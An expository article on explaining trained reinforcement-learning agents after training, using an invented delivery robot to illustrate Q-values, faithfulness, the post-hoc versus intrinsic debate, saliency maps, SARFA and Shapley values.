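# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents after training

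## Trained agents, their policies and the questions people ask about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to games, robotics, autonomous driving and the planning of medical treatment. Often the trained program performs well, but nobody, including its developers, can say why it acts as it does in a given case. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these actions. The field is young, and its terms are still loosely defined. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them.

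### States, actions, rewards and return

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and everything outside it is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

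The designer sets the reward, and the learning process determines how the agent earns it. The same chapter warns designers against rewarding the steps they expect to lead to the goal. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may find ways to take them even if it loses the game. The agent's behaviour needs explaining because the designer specified only the goal.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

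Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts toward the return.

The rule that gives the agent's action in each state is its policy. It may name a single action for each state or give every action a probability. To compare actions one needs their action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s is the return expected if the agent takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

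Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Here E stands for the average over everything that may happen next. A value can differ from the immediate reward. In a small grid world from the same textbook chapter, every move out of one square gives a reward of 10. Under a policy of random moves, the expected return from that square is only 8.8, because the move puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the wall and lose reward.

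Some algorithms learn the Q-values directly. Q-learning starts from guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a better one, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value.

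### A constructed example

This example uses an invented delivery robot, with numbers chosen only to make the ideas easy to check. The robot can take a short corridor or a long one. Its state records whether a person is present and whether its battery is full or low. The expected return of each choice is the sum of a delivery reward, an expected collision penalty and an energy penalty, written in that order.

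| State | Short corridor | Long corridor | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present, battery full | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | 9 − 1 − 2 = 6 | Long |
| Person present, battery low | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 9 − 1 − 6 = 2 | Long |
| Corridor empty, battery full | 10 − 0 − 1 = 9 | 9 − 0 − 2 = 7 | Short |
| Corridor empty, battery low | 10 − 0 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 0 − 6 = 3 | Short |

The robot takes the corridor with the higher return, which is the long one when a person is present and the short one otherwise. The battery level never changes the action in these four states, so someone who saw only the actions would conclude that it is irrelevant. But it does affect the returns. With a person present, the long corridor's return is 3 points higher than the short one's on a full battery, and only 1 point higher on a low one. If the long corridor's return were just over 1 point lower, a robot with a low battery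 would take the short corridor towards the person.

### Why a deep network makes the policy a black box

That table has only four rows, so a person can read all of it. If the robot had a camera, even a picture of 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels could take 2 to the power of 10,000 forms, too many for a table with a row for each. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason developers approximate the policy or the action values, most commonly with a neural network. The network turns the state into an action, or into a Q-value for each action, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the large number of parameters that govern this arithmetic.

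A developer can print out every parameter and get a faithful record of the policy, but that record is useless to almost anyone who wants to know why the robot turned left, because the parameters have no labels and no single one has to correspond to a person or a battery. Such a policy is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. Most explanations of these agents are therefore post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training.

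### How this differs from explaining a classifier

Many of those methods come from work on classifiers, programs that assign a single input, such as a photograph, to a category. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent at any one step resembles a classifier, since both are black boxes that take in a set of features and produce one output. Researchers could therefore reuse, with little change, tools such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output.

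Agents differ from classifiers in that they act over time. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent on a grid that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, with patches of ice that carry a small chance of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, the answer could be that it picked up the blue key some moves ago, that the blue lock lies further on in that direction, or that it puts speed above the risk of the ice. A list of the features of the current square would convey none of this. Gajcin and Dusparic add that several methods for explaining classifiers use the labelled examples from training, and a reinforcement-learning agent has no natural equivalent of that set.

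Explanations that cite the past or the future need some care, however. In the standard theory, the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so the earlier key matters because the agent is holding it now. The future is harder to cite because no network can observe it, although the returns that followed the network's actions in training shaped its parameters. If we explain the robot's detour by the collision it avoids, we are making a claim about where the two corridors lead. That claim leaves open whether anything inside the network represents a collision.

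An agent's behavior can also have causes in its training that can't be found by inspecting the current scene. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment in which some participants noticed that a game-playing agent seemed afraid of damaging its own side. The agent's Q-values did exaggerate the expected penalties for attacking friendly units. The researchers traced this to the learning algorithm, SARSA, which learns while it explores, so its estimates of future rewards and penalties include the effects of mistakes made while exploring.

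Finally, an agent's choices determine which states it meets. A classifier's output for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. But the delivery robot goes the long way round whenever a person is present, so its records contain no case of it squeezing past someone in the short corridor. An explanation drawn from those records has no evidence of what the robot would do there. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that readable copies of a policy, when trained on its recorded actions, may fail in situations that the recordings lack.

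### What people ask

A person who wants an explanation usually wants to know why the agent did something, why it did not do something else, what it will do next, or how it behaves overall. These questions need different answers, even for a robot as simple as the one above.

The first two questions are more alike than they look. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws on work in philosophy and psychology which holds that a "why" question nearly always implies a "rather than". If someone asks why a barn burned down, it is true but unhelpful to cite the oxygen in the air, because the neighbouring barns had oxygen too. The event is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil, and the foil determines which causes are worth citing. A correct answer for one foil may therefore not satisfy someone who has another in mind. Suppose the robot has a full battery, a person is present,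 and it chooses the long corridor. If someone asks why it didn't choose the short one, the answer is that the detour loses 1 point on delivery and 1 on energy but saves 5 on collision. If they ask why it chose the long corridor now when it took the short one an hour ago, the answer is that a person is present now.

*Why?* (2021) describes an interface that lets users name the foil themselves and also ask when, in general, the agent takes a given action. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) describes a system in which a language model answers questions about an agent's behaviour. Its users could ask freely, and they mostly asked for clarification of an earlier answer or what would happen if some feature of the situation were different. For the delivery robot, the answer to "what if the corridor were empty?" is that it would go the short way.

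People sometimes want to know what an agent will do next without needing to know why. Someone who shares the building with the robot, for example, may only want to know which corridor to keep clear. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposes that people without training in the field mostly want to know what consequences the agent expects from its behaviour and whether it rates them as good or bad. This is what the designers believe about their users, and an engineer looking for a fault will want something else.

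People also ask about the agent's character as a whole. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by what they set out to explain. They counted 192 on the whole policy, 105 on single actions, 17 on the course of learning, 11 on one particular run of steps and 3 on the agent's objectives. They argue that all of these miss recurring patterns of behaviour. Their example is a music service that answers one request in ten with the same pop song. The habit calls for an explanation, even though no single choice of the song does. They propose defining such a habit by a function m that assigns each policy a number, which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the delivery robot, m could be the average probability of entering the short corridor when a person is present, and the policy in the table scores 0. The proposal makes the question precise,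 but Rachum and colleagues did not build a method that answers it.

Explanations are usually divided more coarsely, into local and global. A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, for example that the robot went the long way just now because the short corridor had a higher expected penalty from collisions. A global explanation concerns the policy's behaviour across many states, for example that the robot goes the long way whenever a person is present. Usage varies, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also classes explanations of the agent's environment and of how it learned as global. Local explanations do not necessarily add up to a global one. A visitor who receives several of them, all on days when people are about, has no grounds for expecting the robot to take the short corridor on a quiet evening.

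### Whether an explanation is true and whether people can use it

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is true of the agent, and understandable to the extent that its audience can follow and use it. Suppose the visitor sees the robot take the long corridor on a full battery and is told that it did so because it had energy to spare. This explanation is short, clear and consistent with what the visitor saw, but it is false, because the robot also goes the long way on a low battery when a person is present. The printout of the network's parameters is faithful but hard to understand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) set a fairly high standard for understandability, which is that the presentation should let non-experts predict what the system will do.

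People are poor judges of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about programs that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. They argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

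They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation loses something by simplifying. They find it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, which remains difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

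Jacovi and Goldberg find that many such tests assume that two models which always give the same output must reason in the same way. This assumption fails if, for example, one delivery robot estimates the return of both corridors and takes the one with the higher estimate, while another only checks for a person. The two robots act identically in all four states of the table. "It went the long way because the risk of collision outweighed the cost of the detour" describes how the first robot reached its decision. The second robot never weighed anything, although the sentence still correctly describes what it gained by going that way. Functional understanding means knowing how the robot's behaviour depends on its situation, so it doesn't require telling the two apart. Mechanistic understanding does, because it means knowing which internal parts and steps produce the action.

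## What "post-hoc" means and why explanation usually comes after training

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot is given one rule for its behavior: take the long corridor if a person is present, and otherwise take the short one. This may be the robot's actual policy, which its developers wrote as a rule so that people could read it. The rule is then an intrinsic explanation, and it cannot be wrong about the robot's choices. Or the robot may run on a trained neural network, and someone may have worked out the rule later by studying what the robot does. In that case the rule is a post-hoc explanation, and someone has to check it because it can be wrong even if the wording is the same.

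Surveys of the field distinguish post-hoc explanation from intrinsic interpretability in slightly different ways. Puiutta and Veith go mainly by timing. They call a model intrinsically interpretable if its designers limit its complexity during training, and a method post-hoc if it analyses the model after training. Saulières adds that a post-hoc method takes no account of whether the policy is readable. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for an operation that people carry out on it afterwards. A workable definition combines timing and form. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a policy that its designers did not build to be readable.

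Timing alone would not be enough to define "post-hoc", since people also read rule-based policies after training. Puiutta and Veith also point out that post-hoc methods work on readable policies as well as on black boxes. For example, the owner of a robot that runs on 500 rules can read each rule but may still want a summary.

Readability is also a matter of degree. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable. He suggests that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and ends in an action. If it applies ten tests before each action, it can have 1,024 endings, so a person can trace any one decision quickly but cannot keep the whole policy in mind. Lipton concludes that a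 deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Saulières reports a similar problem with a method that Varma published in 2021, which learns a policy as a set of logical clauses but needs so many that the policy is hard to interpret.

### What access a method needs

Methods also differ in the kinds of policy they can explain. A model-agnostic method uses only the agent's behaviour, so it applies to anything that turns states into actions. A model-specific method depends on a particular type of policy. Puiutta and Veith say that post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic, but Saulières describes many that are not. Some convert recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps, into small diagrams of states and transitions. Another, Grad-CAM, works only on convolutional networks, which are common for images. SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed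 to an output, has versions of both kinds. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs, while DeepSHAP uses the network's structure.

Anyone choosing a method has to know what access it requires. The methods in Saulières' survey range from those that need only a log of past behaviour to those that must be in place before training starts.

| Access | What it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
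| Recorded behaviour | Counting and selecting things the agent did | Searching its history for episodes worth showing |
| Queries to the policy | Presenting a chosen state and reading off the action | Altering a state many times and fitting a simple formula to the outputs |
| A simulator | Playing out actions that the agent did not take | Comparing the agent's run with one that a user suggests |
| The network's weights | Tracing an output back through the layers | Finding the pixels to which the output is most sensitive |
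| The training process | Giving the agent, or a second model beside it, something more to learn | Learning a separate value for each kind of reward |

The owner could query the delivery robot to see what it chooses in states missing from its log, such as one where a person is present and the long corridor is blocked. To learn how often that choice would end in a collision, the owner needs a simulator or a risky experiment.

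Many methods need more than one kind of access. HIGHLIGHTS summarises an agent's behaviour with short clips from its runs, using the agent's Q-values to decide which moments matter. Building an abstract policy graph, a diagram that groups similar states, requires the policy, an estimate of how good each state is and recorded interactions. A person with one kind of access doesn't necessarily have the others. A hospital that bought the robot may have years of logs but not the weights, while the manufacturer has the weights but no simulation of that hospital.

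### Methods that surveys file both ways

Reward decomposition trains an agent to keep a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, such as delivery, collision and energy, and to choose actions by their sum. Puiutta and Veith classify it as a post-hoc method. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) classifies it as a transparent algorithm because the agent learns the explanation together with the policy. The two surveys also differ in how they classify the causal models that Madumal and colleagues built for agents in games such as *StarCraft II*. In that method, researchers draw a graph of which quantities affect which others, and a program estimates the equations behind the graph while the agent trains.

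One way to classify such cases is to ask whether the agent would act the same without the explanatory part. The *StarCraft II* agent would, because its learning algorithm does not use a model of the environment to choose actions. The causal model is therefore separate from the policy and can be wrong about it, even though the two were learned at the same time. This makes the causal model closer to a post-hoc explanation.

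Reward decomposition is different because the agent cannot choose an action without the separate Q-values, so they do describe how it reached its choice. But only the last step of the decision can be inspected. Nobody can read how the network arrived at a collision value of −6 rather than −2. A developer could also train a second network to estimate the separate values for a finished agent, without changing the agent's policy. That would be post-hoc by any of the definitions above, and the values would then be estimates of what the agent's choices lead to rather than the numbers it used to choose.

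Attention layers, which give some regions of a network's input more weight than others, are similarly hard to classify. People can display the weights as a picture. Heuillet and colleagues count one network with such layers among the transparent algorithms, while Saulières groups attention with the saliency maps that other methods compute after training. The layer is part of the policy, but the picture doesn't show what later layers do with the regions it marks.

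Programs distilled from a neural policy are harder to classify because they can play two roles. The best-known example is PIRL (Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning), by Verma and colleagues, which first trains a neural network in the ordinary way. It then searches, within an outline that restricts the program's form, for a short program whose actions match the network's as closely as possible. Puiutta and Veith call the result intrinsic, while Saulières lists it among the surrogates, meaning readable stand-ins for an opaque policy. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how developers use the program. If they discard the network and let the program act, the program is the policy, and reading it directly explains the agent's behavior. If they keep the network as the policy and use the program only to understand it, any difference between the two is an error in the explanation.

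*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) objects to dividing methods into "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" because researchers borrowed the division from other kinds of machine learning, where there are no rewards and no sequence of decisions. The survey instead sorts methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. The objection has some force for reward decomposition, where neither label conveys which part of the decision a person can see. But the division still matters to anyone who wants to know whether an explanation could be false.

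### Do neural policies perform better?

The argument for explaining agents after training begins with performance. If neural policies earn the highest return, developers who insist on a readable policy have to give up some of that return. Puiutta and Veith call this the performance-transparency trade-off and illustrate it with a curve on which models become harder to read as they perform better. The curve is schematic and does not plot results.

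Comparisons in practice are more mixed. Verma and colleagues tested PIRL in a car-racing simulator, where the controller sets the acceleration, brake, clutch, gear and steering. Puiutta and Veith report that the neural policy drove faster laps, but the readable program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not been trained on. Someone who expected unfamiliar tracks or faulty sensors might have chosen the program despite its slower laps.

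Other readable policies have come close to neural ones without copying them. Saulières describes decision trees that Silva and colleagues trained directly by reinforcement learning. The trees performed well beside a standard neural network and were easier to interpret in a user study. Heuillet and colleagues say that transparent methods can mostly match the state of the art on the specific tasks they are designed for, but their "transparent" category is very wide. Of the three works they cite in support, one is the attention network mentioned above and another builds on a deep-learning algorithm called DDPG. Good results from such systems do not show that a policy people can read from end to end would do as well.

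How easy a model is to understand depends largely on its inputs. The PIRL experiments used symbolic inputs (named quantities instead of images). A tree that acts on a camera image would have to test the brightness of single pixels, which explains little. Sieusahai and Guzdial avoided this in video games by extracting the characters and objects with their positions, then fitting a tree to those. Lipton describes a related problem outside reinforcement learning, with clinical data. Simple linear models could approach the performance of neural networks only after people had reworked the inputs so heavily that the inputs were no longer easy to understand.

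The premise is therefore most plausible for agents that act on raw images and doubtful for agents with a few meaningful inputs. The delivery robot in the earlier table, for example, has only two inputs, and a single rule gives it the best action in every state.

### Are readable policies harder to train?

Even where a good readable policy exists, trial and error may not find it easily. In a neural network, a small change to a parameter usually makes a small change to the output, so training can improve the policy through many small adjustments, each in the direction that seems to raise the return. A decision tree has no such intermediate steps between testing whether a person is present and testing whether the battery is low. Puiutta and Veith suggest that this kind of difficulty explains the popularity of post-hoc methods. They write that it is apparently easier to simplify an existing complex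 model than to build a simple one from the start.

Researchers have found several ways around the problem. Silva and colleagues trained a tree whose questions have graded answers, which small adjustments can improve, and then converted it into an ordinary tree with yes-or-no answers. The converted tree is a different policy from the one that training optimised, so researchers need to measure its return again. Hein and colleagues searched for sets of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. They tested the candidates in neural-network models of the environment, and Saulières notes that an inaccurate model can lead to the wrong policy. Gu and colleagues (2024) used a tree search to build programs piece by piece and then tuned the numbers in them, which produced small, readable programs.

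These methods show that direct training is possible, but it takes more work because each method needs an extra mechanism that ordinary neural network training does not. In several of them, that mechanism is itself a neural network, which the developers use during training and then set aside. PIRL is the clearest example, because its search would have no target without the neural policy.

### What developers gain by leaving the agent alone

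A post-hoc method leaves the policy unchanged. Lipton counts this as an advantage because people can interpret an opaque model without reducing its performance. Developers can also replace a poor explainer without retraining the agent. The same agent can have several explainers for different people. Heuillet and colleagues distinguish domain experts, people affected by the decisions, developers, executives and regulators, and these groups want explanations for different reasons.

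This flexibility is also possible with a readable policy, not only with a black box. People can add summaries and pictures for different audiences and still check the policy itself when two explanations seem to conflict.

Because developers can change the explanation without changing the agent, they may keep trying explainers until users are satisfied and end up with one that is convincing but false. Lipton warns of this risk and compares it with college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as leadership when the real grounds were discriminatory. He also describes a reinforcement-learning system in which one model chooses the actions and another produces the reasons. The second model learned to reproduce explanations given by human players, so its explanations may sound sensible without describing how the agent makes its decisions.

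Finally, many trained agents already exist, and their owners cannot always retrain them. Explanations that require changes to training come too late for these agents. This is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to build the next agent as a black box. Glanois and colleagues argue that in areas such as driving and medicine, people need to inspect a policy before using it, so the policy has to be interpretable. Owners can also replace an existing network with a program distilled from it, if the program performs well enough.

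### Rudin's objection and the replies to it

The premises above concern cost and convenience, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in 2019, when she argued for using models that are interpretable to begin with. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, sets out her case to answer it. Rudin's argument is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. A completely accurate explanation would be as complicated as the model and equally hard to understand, so any simpler one must be partly false.

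An explanation's errors can fall in the cases that matter most. For example, the delivery robot might make 1,000 trips and meet a person on 40 of them. The rule "it always takes the short corridor" gives the right action on the 960 trips without a person and the wrong one on all 40 trips with a person. Its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the robot, is still 96 per cent.

Oh lists further evidence for the critics. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that widely used methods for scoring input importance, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that many popular methods do not give stable explanations. Work in the theory of computation has also shown that, for most models of any complexity, finding an explanation that is both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard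 or worse, so no known procedure can do it in a reasonable time in every case as models grow.

Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but denies that this makes them worthless. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know to be partly inaccurate. On this view, people should state where the simplification holds and test what it predicts. Oh's example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained neural networks to tell whether pancreas tissue came from someone with type 2 diabetes, then used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered to the classification. The results suggested that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed this statistically, adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

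Oh also argues that a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model just as a readable model simplifies the world, so someone who accepts one simplification has no principled reason to reject the other.

This argument is less convincing for agents than for science. Klein and colleagues wanted to learn about diabetes, and they could test their idea on tissue even if the explanation was wrong about the network. Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long corridor wants to know about the robot. If the robot runs on a readable rule, that rule states exactly what the robot will do, even if it describes the building crudely. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about why the robot took that corridor. Oh limits the defence to supervised learning for scientific discovery, which excludes reinforcement learning, and concedes that the argument rests mainly on one case study and sets no measurable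 standard for when an approximation is good enough.

The demand for testing still applies, however. "It took the long corridor because a person was there" implies that the robot would have taken the short one if nobody had been there, and anyone who can query the policy can check this. The rule with 96 per cent fidelity would fail the first time someone tried it with a person present. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest against explanations that nobody can test, for instance because the owner has only a log. It is weaker where people can put the agent in new situations, although passing a few tests does not guarantee that an explanation holds in others. Lipton similarly writes that those who offer a post-hoc explanation should set a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

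### How usual post-hoc explanation is

Puiutta and Veith found that most methods imitate and simplify a complex model. Their table, which they describe as non-exhaustive, lists 15 methods from 2010 to 2020, of which 12 are post-hoc and 3 intrinsic. Most methods are still post-hoc if the disputed cases are reclassified. The split is 10 to 5 if reward decomposition and the causal model count as intrinsic, and 13 to 2 if the only change is to count PIRL as a surrogate, which makes it post-hoc.

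Heuillet and colleagues reviewed the field at about the same time and found the opposite balance. Their chart lists 14 works under transparent algorithms and only 3 under post-hoc explanation. The difference comes partly from the selection of works and partly from how broadly they define "transparent". Six of the 14 concern representation learning, in which a network condenses raw input into a smaller set of features that people may be able to interpret.

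Saulières' survey is far larger. Among works that give a policy a readable form, it lists 54 that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one, which seems to contradict the idea that explanation usually comes after training. But the 54 include 12 whose inventors were not aiming at interpretability (8 hierarchical policies and 4 sets of trees). Without them the count is 42 to 34. Hierarchical policies are a doubtful case anyway, since they divide a task into named subtasks but may still leave each subtask to a neural network. Without all 20 hierarchical policies and the 4 sets of trees, surrogates outnumber directly learned policies 34 to 30.

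The comparison also covers only one part of the field. Most methods in the survey's other groups are not designed to make the policy itself readable.

| Group in Saulières' survey | Works | Post-hoc or intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Readable policies learned directly | 54 | Intrinsic |
| Readable surrogates | 34 | Post-hoc |
| Summaries of a policy | 29 | Post-hoc |
| Readable descriptions of the environment | 49 | 33 readable by design, 16 derived from an unreadable one |
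| Visual analysis | 10 | Mostly post-hoc |
| Explanations of a sequence of steps | 13 | Mostly post-hoc |
| Importance of features for one action | 54 | Post-hoc, except perhaps 15 that use attention |
| Expected outcomes of one action | 31 | Mixed, with reward decomposition and causal models among them |

A cautious count of post-hoc work, limited to surrogates, summaries and feature-importance methods that do not use attention, gives 102 works. There are 54 works on readable policies, or 87 if environments that are readable by design are included. These totals are rough because some works appear in more than one group. They support the claim that explanation usually came after training in research up to 2024, when Saulières' selection of papers ends, but readable policies clearly account for a substantial share of the work too. All three surveys count publications, so they do not show how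 often people who run trained agents use either kind of explanation.

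## Explaining a decision by what the agent observed

The largest group of post-hoc methods in Saulières' survey explains a single action by the parts of the observation that influenced it. A saliency map marks regions of an image, Shapley values divide a number among named features, and a counterfactual state shows a similar situation in which the agent acts differently. All of these methods change the observation and compare the agent's outputs before and after. The explanation therefore depends on what the method substitutes for the part it removes, and many of the disputes about these methods concern that choice.

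### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Each agent's network gave a score for every action and an estimate of the expected return. To see how much the scores depended on one spot in the current frame, the researchers blurred that spot and ran the network again:

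1. Make a blurred copy, A, of the whole frame I.
2. Pick a location (i, j) and mix the copy into the original around it, pixel by pixel: I′ = I(1 − M) + AM. The mask M is highest at (i, j) and fades towards 0 further away, so only a small patch becomes blurred.
3. Give the network I′ instead of I, leave the earlier frames as they were, and compare the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat this across the image and colour each location by the size of the change.

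The size of the change is the saliency of the location:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores. If the scores for left, stay and right go from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Doing the same with the estimated return gives a second map. To save time, the researchers computed saliency only at every fifth pixel in each direction of the 80-by-80-pixel frames.

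They chose a blur because a grey square would add new edges and colours. Blurring a ball leaves it in the image but makes its position less certain.

In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Surprisingly, while the agent was setting up this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and not the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But their network also had a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame. The network could have used the ball's position in earlier frames, so the ball may have mattered even when its saliency was low.

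Their best evidence came from a test whose answer they already knew. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained some agents with hints that encoded an expert agent's most probable action, and control agents with random hints. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, and the maps of the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels. The method can therefore find a strong dependence that someone has planted, but it is harder to know whether its maps are accurate for an agent that nobody has tampered with.

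### Keeping only what matters to the chosen action

The formula above adds up changes over all actions, so a region can be salient even if blurring it has no effect on the action the user asked about. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse by about the same amount, so earlier methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive.

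Their method, SARFA, excludes both. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b

The drop in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed is Δp. Removing the white queen lowers all the Q-values together and barely changes the shares, so Δp is small. To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the remaining ones and measures how far these shift. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if the shares stay the same. The saliency combines the two quantities:

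K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is high only if both K and Δp are high. When a person is present and the delivery robot's battery is low, the Q-values are 2 for the long corridor and 1 for the short one, which gives the long corridor a share of 0.73. Without the person, the values are 3 and 7 and the long corridor's share falls to 0.02, so Δp is 0.71. There is only one other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. The person's saliency is therefore 0.83.

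Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' marks better than maps from two earlier methods, including the blurring method. This is good evidence that the maps make sense to chess players, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the program may have arrived at the same move in a different way from the players.

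### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. If two lights on the robot's panel both showed a low battery, covering only one might change nothing, so both would look irrelevant. Shapley values deal with this by removing features in every combination.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide the result of a joint effort among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. When Shapley values are used to explain an agent, the features of the state take the place of the parties.

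The method needs a function v(C) that gives the result when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect on this result, over every order in which the features could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over all sets C that leave out i, |C| is the number of features in the set, and n is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. This is the only division that meets four conditions:

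- The contributions add up to the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Features with identical effects get equal credit.
- A feature without any effect gets none.
- If two games are added together, the contributions add too.

The delivery robot has only two features, so the calculation is short. Suppose someone wants to know why the robot prefers the long corridor when a person is present and the battery is low. We want to explain the long corridor's advantage, which is its Q-value minus that of the short one. We compare against a baseline of an empty corridor and a full battery.

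| Features taken from the actual state | State evaluated | Advantage of the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Corridor empty, battery full | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| Person only | Person present, battery full | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Battery only | Corridor empty, battery low | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Both | Person present, battery low | 2 − 1 = 1 |

If we add the person first, the advantage rises by 5, from −2 to 3, and the low battery then lowers it by 2. If we add the battery first, the advantage falls by 2, from −2 to −4, and the person then raises it by 5. The averages are +5 for the person and −2 for the low battery, which add up to the total change of 3. The robot took the detour because of the person and in spite of the battery. The order makes no difference in this example, but in general it does, so the formula averages over orders.

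### How the baseline changes the answer

The same decision gets different explanations with different baselines, just as a "why" question gets different answers with different foils. If the baseline is a person present and a full battery, the advantage starts at 3, the person contributes 0 and the low battery contributes −2. "The person contributed nothing" would then be correct, but very misleading to anyone who did not know the baseline.

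The baseline can be an average over the states the agent meets instead of a single state. If the robot's four states are equally common, the average advantage is −0.5, and the contributions are +2.5 for the person and −1 for the battery. If people are rare, the person's contribution rises towards +5, because few of the states being averaged include a person.

Averaging causes another problem when features are correlated. Suppose people are in the building exactly when the robot's battery is low, and the two remaining states are equally common. One approach averages over the states that fit what is known. Knowing either feature then determines the other, so the person and the battery each get +0.75, even though a low battery makes the detour less attractive. Another approach fills in each missing feature independently. The battery then gets −1 again, but the average includes states that never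 occur, such as a person present and a full battery.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the approach that accounts for these links between features. They acknowledge that it can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The independent approach avoids this. So a user who wants to know which inputs the network uses may need a different calculation from one who wants to know what information the robot's choice reflects.

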